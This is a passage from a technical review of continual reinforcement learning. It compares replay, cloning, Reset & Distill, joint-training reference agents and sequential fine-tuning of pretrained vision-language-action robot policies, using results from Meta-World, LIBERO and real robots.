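Cloning did far better than Perfect Memory with about 1% of the storage, keeping 200,000 states instead of 20 million transitions. The exploration step made little difference on CW10 but helped more on CW20, where every task in the second half has an old policy that may already solve it. EWC also benefited, rising from 0.60 to 0.71 on CW20, while PackNet hardly changed.

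Cloning also improved forward transfer on the long sequences, although it made no difference on pairs of tasks. Fine-tuning had a forward transfer of only 0.19 on CW20. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that retains many tasks can reuse the most relevant parts of what it knows, or because the cloning penalty encourages more general features.

Unlike Perfect Memory, cloning removes old data from the critic's training and gives the actor a different goal on old states. The experiments on pairs of tasks suggest that the change to the critic's training accounts for most of the difference in performance. RECALL shows that even replay with rewards can succeed when the critic's targets are normalized, though it also uses cloning.

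RECALL's advantage over ClonEx-SAC is uncertain. On CW20, Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.90 for RECALL and 0.82 for ClonEx-SAC, but the original study reported 0.87 for ClonEx-SAC. RECALL's 90% confidence interval (0.87 to 0.92) overlaps with ClonEx-SAC's interval from the original study (0.86 to 0.88). RECALL stores about 100 times as much old experience as ClonEx-SAC, for a modest improvement at best.

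Replay with rewards could still have an advantage on tasks that the agent has not finished learning, because stored rewards allow the old policy to improve, whereas cloning can only preserve its behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite RECALL's forgetting of −0.04 on CW20 as evidence that this produced positive backward transfer. That evidence is thin, because PackNet scored −0.04 on CW10 in the same comparison even though it cannot improve on old tasks.

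### When old training blocks new learning

An agent that keeps its old skills may still fail to learn the next one. In *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2025) study agents that fail this way because of what they learned before, even when nothing protects the old skills. An earlier version appeared in 2024 as *Reset & Distill*.

Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned agents on three Meta-World robot-arm tasks: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object past a wall, and closing a window. The agents trained for 3 million steps on each task. SAC and PPO could both learn the pushing and window tasks from scratch, but after training on the sweeping task, they failed completely at pushing. They then did much better on the window task.

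The recovery on the third task suggests that the networks had not simply lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning. The usual signs of lost plasticity conflicted during the pushing task. Many of the networks' units were inactive, which suggests a loss, but the weights were still changing a great deal. Four methods designed to preserve plasticity left success on pushing far below that of an agent trained from scratch.

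To see how common the problem is, the researchers ran 780 two-task experiments, testing PPO and SAC on 39 pairings of task groups with ten random seeds each. The problem was generally worse with PPO than with SAC. With SAC, plate-sliding tasks rarely caused the problem or were affected by it. Pushing tasks did little harm to later tasks but were hard to learn second, and sweeping tasks both caused the problem and were affected by it.

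These results seem to conflict with Wołczyk and colleagues' results on 100 pairs, where keeping the old actor and critic improved learning on average and clearly harmed it on only four pairs. The two studies used different tasks, network sizes and training lengths. Wołczyk and colleagues also gave each task a new output layer. When they kept the critic's old output layer instead, carrying over the critic harmed learning on 19 pairs rather than 5, so output layers may explain part of the disagreement.

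Ahn and colleagues' remedy, Reset & Distill, separates learning from remembering by using two sets of networks:

1. An online actor and critic start from random weights and learn the current task by trial and error.
2. The trained online actor generates a large set of states and action probabilities.
3. A second actor, which never interacts with the environment, learns to reproduce these probabilities. This is called distillation. At the same time, it rehearses a small stored sample from each earlier task.
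4. The agent keeps a small sample of the new data for later rehearsal and resets the online networks.

The second actor's loss is

L = sum over new states of KL(π_online, π_second) + sum over stored old states of KL(π_second, π_old)

where π_old stands for the stored probabilities. Neither term contains a reward or a value estimate, so the second actor needs no critic.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already used periodic resets to stop an agent from relying too much on its earliest experience. After a reset, the agent can relearn from its replay buffer. In continual learning, resetting the only network would erase what it had learned about old tasks, so Reset & Distill keeps that knowledge in a second network. FAME later adopted a similar division, but checks whether the old weights would be a good starting point before discarding them.

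An ablation on the three-task sequence shows that the reset has to be complete. Progress & Compress also learns each task in one network and then transfers it to another, but it feeds features from the old network into the new learner through a connection called an adaptor. Ahn and colleagues tried it with and without the adaptor, and with and without a reset. Only the version with a reset and no adaptor learned the pushing task, so access to the old features was enough to block learning even when the weights were new.

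The researchers then tested longer sequences of eight tasks. They built an easy sequence from pairs that had caused no trouble and a hard one with six harmful pairs. They also ran eight randomly chosen tasks in random orders. In the table, transfer is the success rate just after training on a task minus the success rate of an agent trained on it from scratch. All results are for SAC.

| Sequence | Measure | Fine-tuning | ClonEx-SAC | Reset & Distill |
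|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Transfer | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Easy | Forgetting | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Hard | Transfer | −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Hard | Forgetting | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Random | Transfer | −0.19 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Random | Forgetting | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

ClonEx-SAC retained what it learned on all three kinds of sequence, but on the hard one it learned the tasks no better than fine-tuning did. Reset & Distill forgot similarly little and learned nearly as well as separate agents. The hard sequence exaggerates Reset & Distill's usual advantage, because the researchers built it from pairs of tasks known to cause trouble, but the advantage was also clear in the random orders. When both methods used PPO on the hard sequence, transfer was −0.61 for cloning and slightly positive for Reset & Distill.

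The method gives up any benefit from earlier tasks, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. That would be a significant loss on a sequence such as CW20, where ClonEx-SAC achieved a forward transfer of 0.54.

### Limits of memory and limits of the training loss

Reset & Distill also provides evidence on how much data cloning has to store. Ahn and colleagues varied the sample kept from each old task between 1,000 and 10,000 states on the hard sequence and found no noticeable difference in the final success rate. They did not look for the sample size below which performance drops. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so 1,000 states amount to about two full-length episodes. In the assembly tasks of Kim and colleagues, forgetting was about three times as high with 10 stored episodes as with 100, so the necessary amount probably depends on the tasks.

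The amount of data used to copy a new skill into the second network mattered more. Success improved as the researchers increased this set from 10,000 to 1 million states. They explain that a small set gives the network too few training samples. A smaller set also means fewer updates, because training makes a fixed number of passes through the data, so longer training might make up for some of the difference. This set doesn't grow with the number of tasks, since the agent keeps only a small sample after copying.

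The source of the copied states also matters. Ahn and colleagues found that reusing SAC's own replay buffer could make the second actor worse, because much of that experience came from earlier, less skilled behaviour, so they collected new experience with the trained actor. ClonEx-SAC did well with states from the old buffer, but its actor had already learned the task and only needed to retain it.

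Memory limits an agent when it no longer has any data from an old task, or has too few states to represent it. Perfect Memory kept every transition, so its failure to learn new tasks came from the way it trained a shared critic on that data. Its mild forgetting is partly a limit of any buffer, because a buffer does not contain the outcomes of actions the agent never tried. Cloning avoids that limit by preserving actions without estimating their value. The failures that Ahn and colleagues found in fine-tuned agents involve no old data, so a larger buffer would not address them.

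Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, mostly with SAC and small networks that take a short list of numbers as input. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for other algorithms or environments. Ahn and colleagues found that old training can also block new learning in the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control tasks, and their published study adds results on Atari. There is less evidence outside Meta-World that the shared critic is the cause. Perfect Memory also used SAC in COOM's first-person games, yet it ranked first or second on the four-task sequences. Repeating the experiments with separate critics and normalized rewards in COOM would show whether its games avoid the problem because their rewards are similar in size or for some other reason.

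## Joint training on all tasks as the standard of comparison

A final success rate of 0.60 may be good or poor, depending on what the same network could have reached without having to learn the tasks one at a time. To find out, researchers usually train another agent on all the tasks together, which they call a multi-task reference, an upper bound or an oracle. It is an oracle in that it has access to every task throughout training, which a sequential learner lacks. Because it keeps practising all the tasks, it has little opportunity to forget.

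Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022) call joint training on all tasks a "soft upper bound" in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*. The bound is soft because sequential agents sometimes match or beat it, as PackNet did in Continual World.

### Four kinds of reference

Papers use these names for at least four different procedures:

- Online joint training: one agent acts in all the tasks throughout and learns from fresh experience of each. The simultaneous DMLab runs and the interleaved parking runs were of this kind.
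- Retraining from scratch: whenever a task arrives, a new network trains on that task and all earlier ones.
- Offline joint training: a network trains on stored data from all the tasks but can't act in them again. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, describe joint training as equivalent to experience replay with an infinitely large buffer.
- One expert per task: a separate network learns each task. *CRoSS* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, uses this reference for its arm-reaching tasks, and every expert reached a success rate of 100%.

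The difference between storing all past data and training on all tasks at once matters more in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because stored experience doesn't include the outcomes of actions the agent never tried. On the ten tasks of CW10, Perfect Memory, which keeps all past experience, finished with an average success rate of 0.29, while an agent that could act in all ten tasks throughout training reached 0.51.

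Experts avoid any conflict between tasks, but they also can't benefit from what the tasks share. On DMLab, one network trained on all three tasks did slightly better than three separate networks, so the experts were not an upper bound there. In other experiments, experts do better than joint training. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) reports an average success rate on 25 Meta-World tasks of 0.816 for expert teachers, 0.765 for a joint policy and 0.686 for its sequential method. The sequential policy reaches 90% of the joint policy's success rate and 84% of the experts'.

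### The cost of retraining

Suppose 20 different tasks arrive one after another, and each needs a million steps of training. A sequential agent takes 20 million steps in total. If a new network trains from scratch at every arrival, the first run takes 1 million steps, the second 2 million, and the last 20 million:

1 + 2 + … + 20 = (20 × 21)/2 = 210 million

That is 10.5 times as much training as one sequential pass. With T tasks the ratio is (T + 1)/2, so it would be 50.5 with 100 tasks.

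A benchmark needs only one joint run, after the last task has arrived, and this run takes 20 million steps, the same as the sequential agent. Joint training takes more steps when a system has to work well after each new task arrives, because it has to be retrained each time.

An agent that stores the old data needs only 20 million steps of interaction, but if it makes one update per step of data, it still makes 210 million updates. Wołczyk and colleagues needed about 100 hours on an eight-core machine for their 20-million-step sequence. At that speed, 210 million steps would take about six weeks. Limiting all the retraining to 20 million steps in total would leave each task only about 95,000 steps per run.

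### When joint training is an upper bound

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) proves that joint training gives the best possible continual learner under one main assumption: some setting of the weights minimizes the loss of every task at once. Consider the joint loss

L(θ) = α₁L₁(θ) + α₂L₂(θ) + … + α_T L_T(θ)

where each α is a positive number that sets how much a task counts. This sum can't be lower than it is when every task is at its own minimum. If shared weights reach all those minima, then minimizing the sum means minimizing every term, whatever the values of α. Without a shared solution, the values of α determine which tasks suffer.

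The theorem also concerns the true minimum, which training may not find. For an actual joint run to serve as an upper bound, several things have to hold:

1. The network has enough capacity for all the tasks.
2. Training finds weights that make good use of that capacity.
3. The tasks' rewards are on similar scales, so that none dominates the updates.
4. Each task gets as much data as it does in the sequential run.
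5. The agent can tell which task it faces, if the tasks call for different actions.

Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?*, note that several benchmarks support the usual assumption that joint training is an upper bound, but that it has no rigorous justification. They suggest that a few harmful tasks could reduce a joint learner's overall performance, while a sequential learner might protect its performance on the other tasks. In their experiments, each task trained an image network to ignore one kind of alteration to the picture, and sequential training often beat joint training. If harmful tasks are the reason, the assumption of a shared solution fails. However, the experiments used unlabelled images rather than reinforcement learning, so they show only that sequential training can beat joint training.

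The fourth condition can explain why joint training usually outperforms sequential training. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a sequentially trained robot policy performed about 5% worse than its jointly trained reference, but matched it after getting twice as many training episodes on its weakest tasks.

Sequential training sometimes beats joint training by a margin too small to need an explanation. *CGL* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical user interfaces, calls joint training the theoretical upper bound, but under one task order its sequential method slightly exceeded the 82.41% accuracy of joint reinforcement learning. Joint supervised training on the same tasks reached 83.48%, so the bound varied by about one percentage point with the training algorithm.

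### Continual World's joint learner

Continual World trained its joint learner on all ten CW10 tasks at the same time, with each task included once. The learner's final success rate was 0.51, or 0.65 with PopArt, the reward normalization that RECALL later used. In the main results on CW10, PackNet scored 0.83 and EWC scored 0.66, about the same as the joint learner with PopArt. PackNet also reached 0.80 on CW20, though CW10 is the closer comparison.

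Unbalanced rewards explain part of the shortfall. On CW10, normalization narrowed the gap between the plain joint learner and PackNet from 0.32 to 0.18. Wołczyk and colleagues conjecture that sequential methods also benefit from a critic that only has to represent the current task.

Lack of capacity in the actor is an unlikely cause, since PackNet reserved only 5% of the actor's weights for each training period on the longer sequence and still reached 0.80. The critic could have been too small for ten tasks, or training could have failed to find good weights for it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

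Sequential fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, reached an average success of 0.84 on the CW10 tasks just after training on each one, so it learned them better one at a time than the joint agent learned them together. PackNet then retained what it had learned. Joint training was a poor upper bound here because this algorithm learned these tasks poorly when trained on them jointly, and a better joint learner might have changed the ranking.

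### 3RL, a recurrent agent that matched its reference

PackNet had outperformed a jointly trained agent of a different design, so Caccia and colleagues made a stricter comparison. They matched each of their replay methods with a jointly trained agent that had the same architecture.

Their own method, 3RL (replay-based recurrent reinforcement learning), receives no task label. It extends soft actor-critic by giving the actor and the critic each a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. Each network summarizes the states, actions and rewards of the last 15 steps in 30 numbers, which the actor or critic receives as extra input. The agent can therefore infer the task during an episode and adjust its behaviour.

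3RL also replays old experience. Caccia and colleagues capped old data at 80% of each batch so that it wouldn't crowd out data from the current task.

They tested the agents on MW20, the first 20 Meta-World tasks in alphabetical order, with 500,000 steps per task and eight runs per method. 3RL was the only method to match its jointly trained counterpart. It also matched the other jointly trained agents, including those that received task labels. Replay agents that had a task label as input, or a separate output layer for each task, fell far below their own jointly trained counterparts. The evidence that 3RL matched joint training is that the learning curves overlap, which doesn't rule out a modest difference.

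However, joint training did not set a very high standard. In the first version of the paper, Caccia and colleagues note that separate experts still gave the best performance on single tasks. On CW10, with a million steps per task, the sequential agents learned only four of the ten tasks. Three of these came after the first task, and on those 3RL learned faster than the other sequential agents and even the experts. This is evidence of forward transfer, especially since 3RL spent most of its updates on old data.

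Caccia and colleagues think the recurrent network helps by reducing conflict between the tasks' gradients. Opening a door and closing it both begin with grasping the handle, but one then requires pulling and the other pushing. An agent that can infer the task from recent steps can use the same grasping behavior for both and learn the rest separately. They measured conflict as the variance of the gradients within a batch, which had a correlation of −0.75 with success. Instability in the critic's estimates had a correlation of −0.81 with success.

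These correlations are compatible with the explanation but don't establish it. An agent that has learned its tasks well makes smaller errors, which produce smaller gradients, so low variance could be a result of success. Other results rule out some alternatives. Adding the recurrent network lowered performance on single tasks by 8.2% on average, so 3RL was not simply better at learning individual tasks. Its weights were also no more stable than those of other replay agents, and larger networks did not help.

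Caccia and colleagues also compared 3RL with its joint counterpart on simpler problems, where each task was to move a point to the maximum of a quadratic function with up to 32 dimensions. They made more than 80,000 runs with randomly chosen settings. 3RL appeared to beat the joint agent on the high-dimensional problems when they averaged the middle half of the results, but they found no clear pattern between methods among the best tenth of runs. 3RL's advantage therefore seems to come from tolerating poor settings, under which the joint agent does not meet the condition of successful training.

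Tuning may also have affected the match on MW20. SAC has a setting for how strongly it rewards unpredictable behaviour, and the sequential agents adjusted it automatically. The joint agents used a fixed value, apparently because automatic adjustment harmed their performance. Caccia and colleagues suspect that the original Meta-World agents avoided this problem by adjusting the setting separately for each task. A joint agent that did the same might have been harder to match.

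Reward imbalance is a less likely cause in Caccia and colleagues' experiments than in Continual World, because they used the second version of Meta-World and Continual World used the first. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the second version put rewards on a more consistent scale across tasks. Its observations also contain about three times as many values, so joint scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

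### Different actions in the same state

Joint training can fail completely if the agent can't tell which task it faces. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, gave an agent two pendulum tasks with the same observations. One rewarded it for holding the pendulum at +90° and the other for holding it at −90°.

An agent with one policy and a replay buffer shared by both tasks, whose goals were +90° and −90°, learned to hold the pendulum at 0°. A joint objective favours this compromise if the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the goal. At 0°, the pendulum is one right angle from each goal, so the total penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. At +90°, it solves one task perfectly but is two right angles from the other goal, so the total is 0² + 2² = 4. The compromise has the lower total, although it solves neither task.

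Kessler and colleagues' method, OWL, gives each task its own output layers on top of shared ones. It protects the shared layers with EWC and empties the replay buffer when a new task begins. OWL can run without a task label at test time. It tries its policies during the episode and increasingly uses those whose value estimates fit the rewards it receives. On the pendulum, this worked almost as well as giving it the label.

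They also used small mazes in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, so different mazes can look identical at the start. The agents went through five mazes three times, with 750,000 steps per visit. The table gives final performance over ten runs for five mazes with a single wall and for a mixed set in which two mazes also have a locked door.

| Method | Single-wall mazes | Mixed mazes |
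|---|---|---|
| Replay with one policy and one buffer | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, task inferred | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL, task given | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Replay with separate buffers and output layers | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The replay agent's buffer held 4 million steps, enough for a full cycle through the five mazes, so its failure was not due to missing data. Replay with a separate buffer and output layer for each task solved both sets almost perfectly, and Kessler and colleagues treat it as the upper bound. It is a much better reference than the single policy because it meets the condition that task identity is known. If the reference lacked task information, OWL would appear to far exceed the upper bound, and a useless agent could appear to reach it.

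3RL is an intermediate case. It has one policy and no task label, but its recent history can indicate the task. The history helps only if the early steps of an episode contain some clue, such as a reward that differs between the tasks.

### Drops during joint training

Adding tasks to the joint objective as they arrive takes less computation than retraining from scratch, because the network keeps its weights. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach on three balancing tasks. The tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each rotated the four observation numbers differently, and the agent also received a task label. When a new task arrived, the agent kept acting in the earlier ones, and every update drew equally on all tasks so far.

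For each of the four algorithms tested, performance on old tasks still dropped sharply after at least one task change, then recovered partly or fully. The pattern appeared over 50 runs and persisted when the researchers kept the old replay buffers and the optimizer's internal state across the change. All four algorithms could learn the three tasks when trained on them together from the start, so neither conflict between the tasks nor limited capacity explains the drop.

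Pusch and colleagues also tested weights along a straight line between the network's weights before and after learning a new task. For both versions of SAC, performance on the first task stayed high along the whole line, although it had dropped temporarily during training. A path that avoided the drop therefore existed, but training didn't follow it.

Such drops are easy to miss when tests are infrequent. Pusch and colleagues tested the agents every 15 steps after a task change, while Continual World tests agents every 20,000 steps. A joint run that continues from old weights can therefore be a sound reference for final scores but a poor one for performance during the sequence.

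### Reading a gap to the reference

A gap to the joint reference is not a measure of forgetting, because it also depends on how well each agent learned the tasks in the first place. It splits into two parts:

gap = (joint score − success just after training) + forgetting

The table applies this to CW10, with the normalized joint learner's 0.65 as the reference. A negative gap means the sequential agent did better.

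| Method | Gap | Part due to learning | Part due to forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.74 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| L2 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| EWC | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| PackNet | −0.18 | −0.18 | 0.00 |

Perfect Memory's gap comes almost entirely from failing to learn the tasks. EWC forgot a little but has almost no gap, because it learned the tasks slightly better than the joint agent. If the reference were the unnormalized joint learner, every gap would be 0.14 lower, and EWC would seem to outperform joint training comfortably.

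A fair reference run uses the same network, algorithm, task information, reward scaling, benchmark version and amount of training as the sequential agent. Lanzillota and colleagues match the number of updates and the batch size. With 20 tasks and batches of 128, a joint agent sees an average of 6.4 examples of each task per update. Over 20 million updates, it sees 128 million examples per task, the same number a sequential agent sees in one million updates on that task.

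The joint learner and the sequential methods should be tuned with equal effort, but they don't need the same settings. Wołczyk and colleagues searched separately for the joint learner's batch size and learning rate, and its best learning rate was a tenth of the one they used for the sequential methods. A shared learning rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

Even a perfectly matched joint run may be the wrong target if old tasks never return. Lanzillota and colleagues compare joint training with restarting from random weights for each task, scoring each agent by its average error on the task it currently faces. Joint training can give the agent a head start, but old data may keep it from fully adapting. Suppose the head start prevents 50 failed episodes, while the old data raise the eventual failure rate by 0.01. Joint training then has fewer failures on tasks shorter than 5,000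 episodes and more on longer ones. In their experiments with controlled drift, training on a window of recent tasks beat both. They accept joint training as the standard where memory matters for its own sake, as it does for a robot that must still be able to close the tap.

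## Fine-tuning large pretrained policies on successive tasks

Most agents in the previous sections were small networks that started from random weights. Many robot policies now start as a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. These models are pretrained on huge collections of images, text and recorded robot movements. In March 2026, *Simple Recipe Works* reported that they can learn a series of tasks with almost no forgetting, using only sequential fine-tuning. Agents trained with the same method in Continual World had lost about 94% of what they learned.

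### Sequential fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

The main experiments used OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion weights, on three suites of simulated LIBERO tasks. In the spatial suite, the robot picks up a black bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. In the object suite, it puts various groceries in a basket. The long suite has tasks with several steps, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. The model was trained on five tasks from each suite in turn, then tested on the other five to measure its general ability.

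The researchers first trained the model on a few demonstrations, which raised its success rate above 50%. It then learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training on each task lasted 10,240 episodes, or 5,120 in the long suite.

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an on-policy method. It makes a group of attempts, here eight, and scores each one against the others:

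advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. GRPO uses no critic, so the shared-critic failure that ruined Perfect Memory cannot occur.

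The researchers also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, was 32, so adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The table gives the final success rate followed by forgetting, averaged over three runs. Forgetting here is backward transfer with the sign changed, and it differs from LIBERO's own score.

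| Method | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.569 | 0.556 | 0.830 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.812, 0.003 | 0.932, 0.010 | 0.898, −0.024 |
| Separate adapter for each task | 0.796, 0.000 | 0.924, 0.000 | 0.884, 0.000 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 0.802, 0.006 | 0.888, 0.045 | 0.888, −0.002 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.734, 0.047 | 0.891, 0.008 | 0.876, 0.007 |
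| SLCA | 0.699, −0.006 | 0.841, −0.016 | 0.869, −0.013 |
| EWC | 0.661, 0.007 | 0.826, 0.001 | 0.866, 0.008 |
| RETAIN | 0.660, 0.029 | 0.766, 0.008 | 0.862, 0.016 |
| Joint training | 0.858 | 0.957 | 0.905 |

Dark Experience Replay stores the model's old outputs and trains the model to reproduce them. SLCA uses a lower learning rate for the pretrained layers than for the layers that output actions. RETAIN keeps only part of the weight change after each task.

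Sequential fine-tuning had the highest final score of any sequential method on every suite, although its lead over separate adapters and expert replay was sometimes within the noise. Fine-tuning caused almost no forgetting, so the methods designed to prevent it mostly slowed learning. EWC, for example, forgot almost nothing on the spatial suite but gained only 0.09 over the starting model, compared with 0.24 for fine-tuning.

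Joint training, the multi-task reference, still scored slightly higher on the trained tasks. Sequential fine-tuning did better on the held-out tasks in two of the three suites. In the spatial suite, it raised held-out success from 0.515 to 0.571, compared with 0.512 after joint training. The researchers suggest that a changing objective may keep the model from overfitting to the training tasks, but they have no firm explanation.

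The forgetting of −0.024 on the long suite means that performance on earlier tasks improved slightly during later training. The standard error is 0.010, so this is better evidence of positive backward transfer than the tiny gains in Continual World, but it comes from only three runs.

Forgetting stayed low when the researchers changed the camera position, the lighting or the robot's location from task to task, and when they tried three other task orders. It also stayed low for two other models in different simulators. Average forgetting did not exceed 0.016 in any of these tests. A model trained successively on 30 tasks from the three LIBERO suites also retained its skills well.

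These sequences are easier than Continual World in two ways. The spatial tasks all consist of moving the same bowl to a plate, so there is little reason for them to conflict. The researchers also chose training tasks on which the model already had some success, so training refined skills instead of creating them. The test with the most varied actions used the model Pi0 on kitchen tasks such as turning on a tap, closing a drawer and pressing a button on a coffee machine. Forgetting was again close to zero, but the success rate rose only from 0.189 to 0.295, so the model had little new skill to lose.

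### Removing one ingredient at a time

The researchers then repeated the spatial experiment in three versions, each with one change. In the first, they trained the model on 432 recorded demonstrations instead of using reinforcement learning. In the second, they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. In the third, they replaced the large model with a network of 12 million weights, first trained on 30 demonstrations.

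The paper does not report the success rate just after training, but with five tasks, this rate equals the reported final success rate plus four fifths of the reported forgetting.

| Version | Before training | Just after each task | Forgetting | Final | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Supervised training | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
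| All weights trained | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Small network | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Only the supervised version showed classic forgetting. It learned each task better than the original did, then lost most of what it had learned. Reinforcement learning made the other two versions worse even at the task they were practising. Just after training on a task, their success rate on it was lower than before the sequence began.

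The forgetting score excludes much of this damage because it measures only what a policy loses after training on a task. By the time the small network began training on a new task, its success rate on that task had already fallen by an average of 0.63 from its starting level, which was nearly all its initial skill.

The ablation shows that the method needs all three components, but it's less clear why. The version that trained all the weights used the learning rate chosen for LoRA's small adapter. That rate may be too high for the whole network, and the researchers did not report results with a lower one. The small network differed from the large model in size, architecture and pretraining all at once.

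LoRA's benefit doesn't seem to depend on a very low rank. At rank 512, forgetting was still only 0.006, although the weight changes had about the same average rank as in full fine-tuning. But the changes were about a tenth as large in total and spread more evenly over the layers. The researchers emphasize the even spread, but the smaller size of the changes could explain the low forgetting equally well.

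To explain the benefit of a large model, they measured how strongly the new task's gradient pointed in directions that matter to the pretraining tasks. For a gradient g and Fisher matrix F, the measure is

E = (gᵀFg) / (gᵀg)

The curvature term from the theory section, divided by the squared length of the gradient, averaged 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one. The researchers argue that a network with billions of weights can change in many directions without disturbing old skills. The comparison is suggestive at best, because they divided F by its largest entry in each network, and a single extreme entry could make the large model's value look small.

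### Pretrained models that learn by imitation

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, another study from March 2026, also used LIBERO but trained its pretrained models only by imitation, not from reward. Without replay, the models forgot heavily. On the ten object tasks, Pi0 scored 0.70 and GR00T N1.5 scored 0.75 on LIBERO's forgetting metric (higher is worse). EWC hardly helped. These results agree with the supervised ablation in *Simple Recipe Works*, so the two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest.

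The two pretrained models resisted forgetting when they replayed a little old data. After each task, the researchers stored 10, 100 or 1,000 random observation-action pairs, and half of the training data then came from stored pairs. They compared the pretrained models, each with about 3 billion weights, with small policies that learned robot control from scratch, including a transformer with about 15 million weights.

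The table gives forgetting averaged over three of LIBERO's four suites. The percentage is roughly the share of its original success that each policy lost.

| Samples kept per task | Pi0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.2% of the data) | 0.583 (69%) | 0.747 (79%) | 0.710 (97%) |
| 100 (2%) | 0.117 (14%) | 0.184 (20%) | 0.463 (69%) |
| 1,000 (20%) | 0.001 (0%) | 0.016 (2%) | 0.262 (40%) |

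With 100 samples per task, about as many steps as a single demonstration, Pi0 lost far less than the small transformer. With only 10, Pi0, GR00T and the transformer all forgot most of what they had learned. GR00T's forgetting score was higher than the transformer's in that case, but only because its success rate had been higher before the forgetting.

The fourth suite, LIBERO-10, has more varied scenes and goals, and the models forgot more there with 100 stored samples. Pi0's forgetting was 0.229, about 39% of its original success, and GR00T's was 0.525, about 61%. The number of samples a pretrained model must store therefore depends on how different the tasks are.

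An experiment compared three versions of Pi0 with the same architecture to isolate the effect of pretraining. One had the full pretraining, one had learned from images and text but not from robot data, and one started from random weights. With 1,000 samples per task in the replay buffer, none of them forgot much on average, but the two pretrained versions learned the tasks better. They reached success rates of 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.66 for the version that started from random weights. Pretraining affected forgetting more when the buffer was smaller.

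Larger models also seem to forget less, even without pretraining. Among versions of Pi0 trained from scratch, the smallest had a forgetting score of 0.110 and the largest −0.052. Size may therefore explain part of the large gap between Pi0 and the small transformer, though the two also differed in architecture and training settings.

A pretrained model may also keep more of an old skill than its success rate suggests. The researchers took the part of Pi0 that processes images and language, after training on the next task, and retrained the policy on the old task's full data. Pi0 regained its earlier peak in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while the small transformer needed 33% on one suite and between 136% and 187% on the others. Pi0's fast recovery resembles the rapid relearning that Hetherington and Seidenberg observed decades earlier. However, a robot in use would still lack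 the skill until someone retrained it, and the retraining here used all the old data.

### Real robots

In May 2026, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* tested whether these findings carry over to physical robots. It criticizes the simulated studies for using tasks that are too similar to each other and may overlap with the pretraining data. It also objects that training often scales the robot's actions using statistics from the whole task sequence, including tasks the model hasn't been trained on yet.

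The researchers collected 4,000 demonstrations of ten tasks, including stacking, hanging and folding clothes. Five tasks used one arm and five used two. They again trained the model by imitation, this time using π0.5, which belongs to the same family as Pi0. They gave partial credit for completed steps, so the scores below are not plain success rates.

| Training | One arm, final score | One arm, BWT | Two arms, final score | Two arms, BWT |
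|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 0.869 | – | 0.880 | – |
| Joint training | 0.826 | – | 0.832 | – |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.314 | −0.810 | 0.383 | −0.686 |
| Sequential with replay | 0.972 | +0.015 | 0.972 | +0.019 |

Without replay, the model forgot nearly everything except the last task and parts of the one or two before it. With replay, it forgot nothing and outperformed a model trained jointly on all the tasks with the same amount of computation. The researchers attribute the joint model's lower score to conflicting gradients. On the one-arm tasks, most of the difference comes from a single task, on which joint training scored 0.333 and replay scored 1.000. The two-arm results are more convincing because replay scored higher on all five tasks.

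Very small buffers worked here too. Backward transfer was −0.09 with a buffer of 0.2% of the episodes, and slightly positive with 2%. If these percentages are of the 2,500 one-arm episodes, the smallest buffer held only five episodes.

The replay results agree with the LIBERO study, but they don't show whether a physical robot needs replay if it learns from reward. So far, the evidence that replay is unnecessary when learning from reward comes from simulation.

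### Why on-policy learning may forget less

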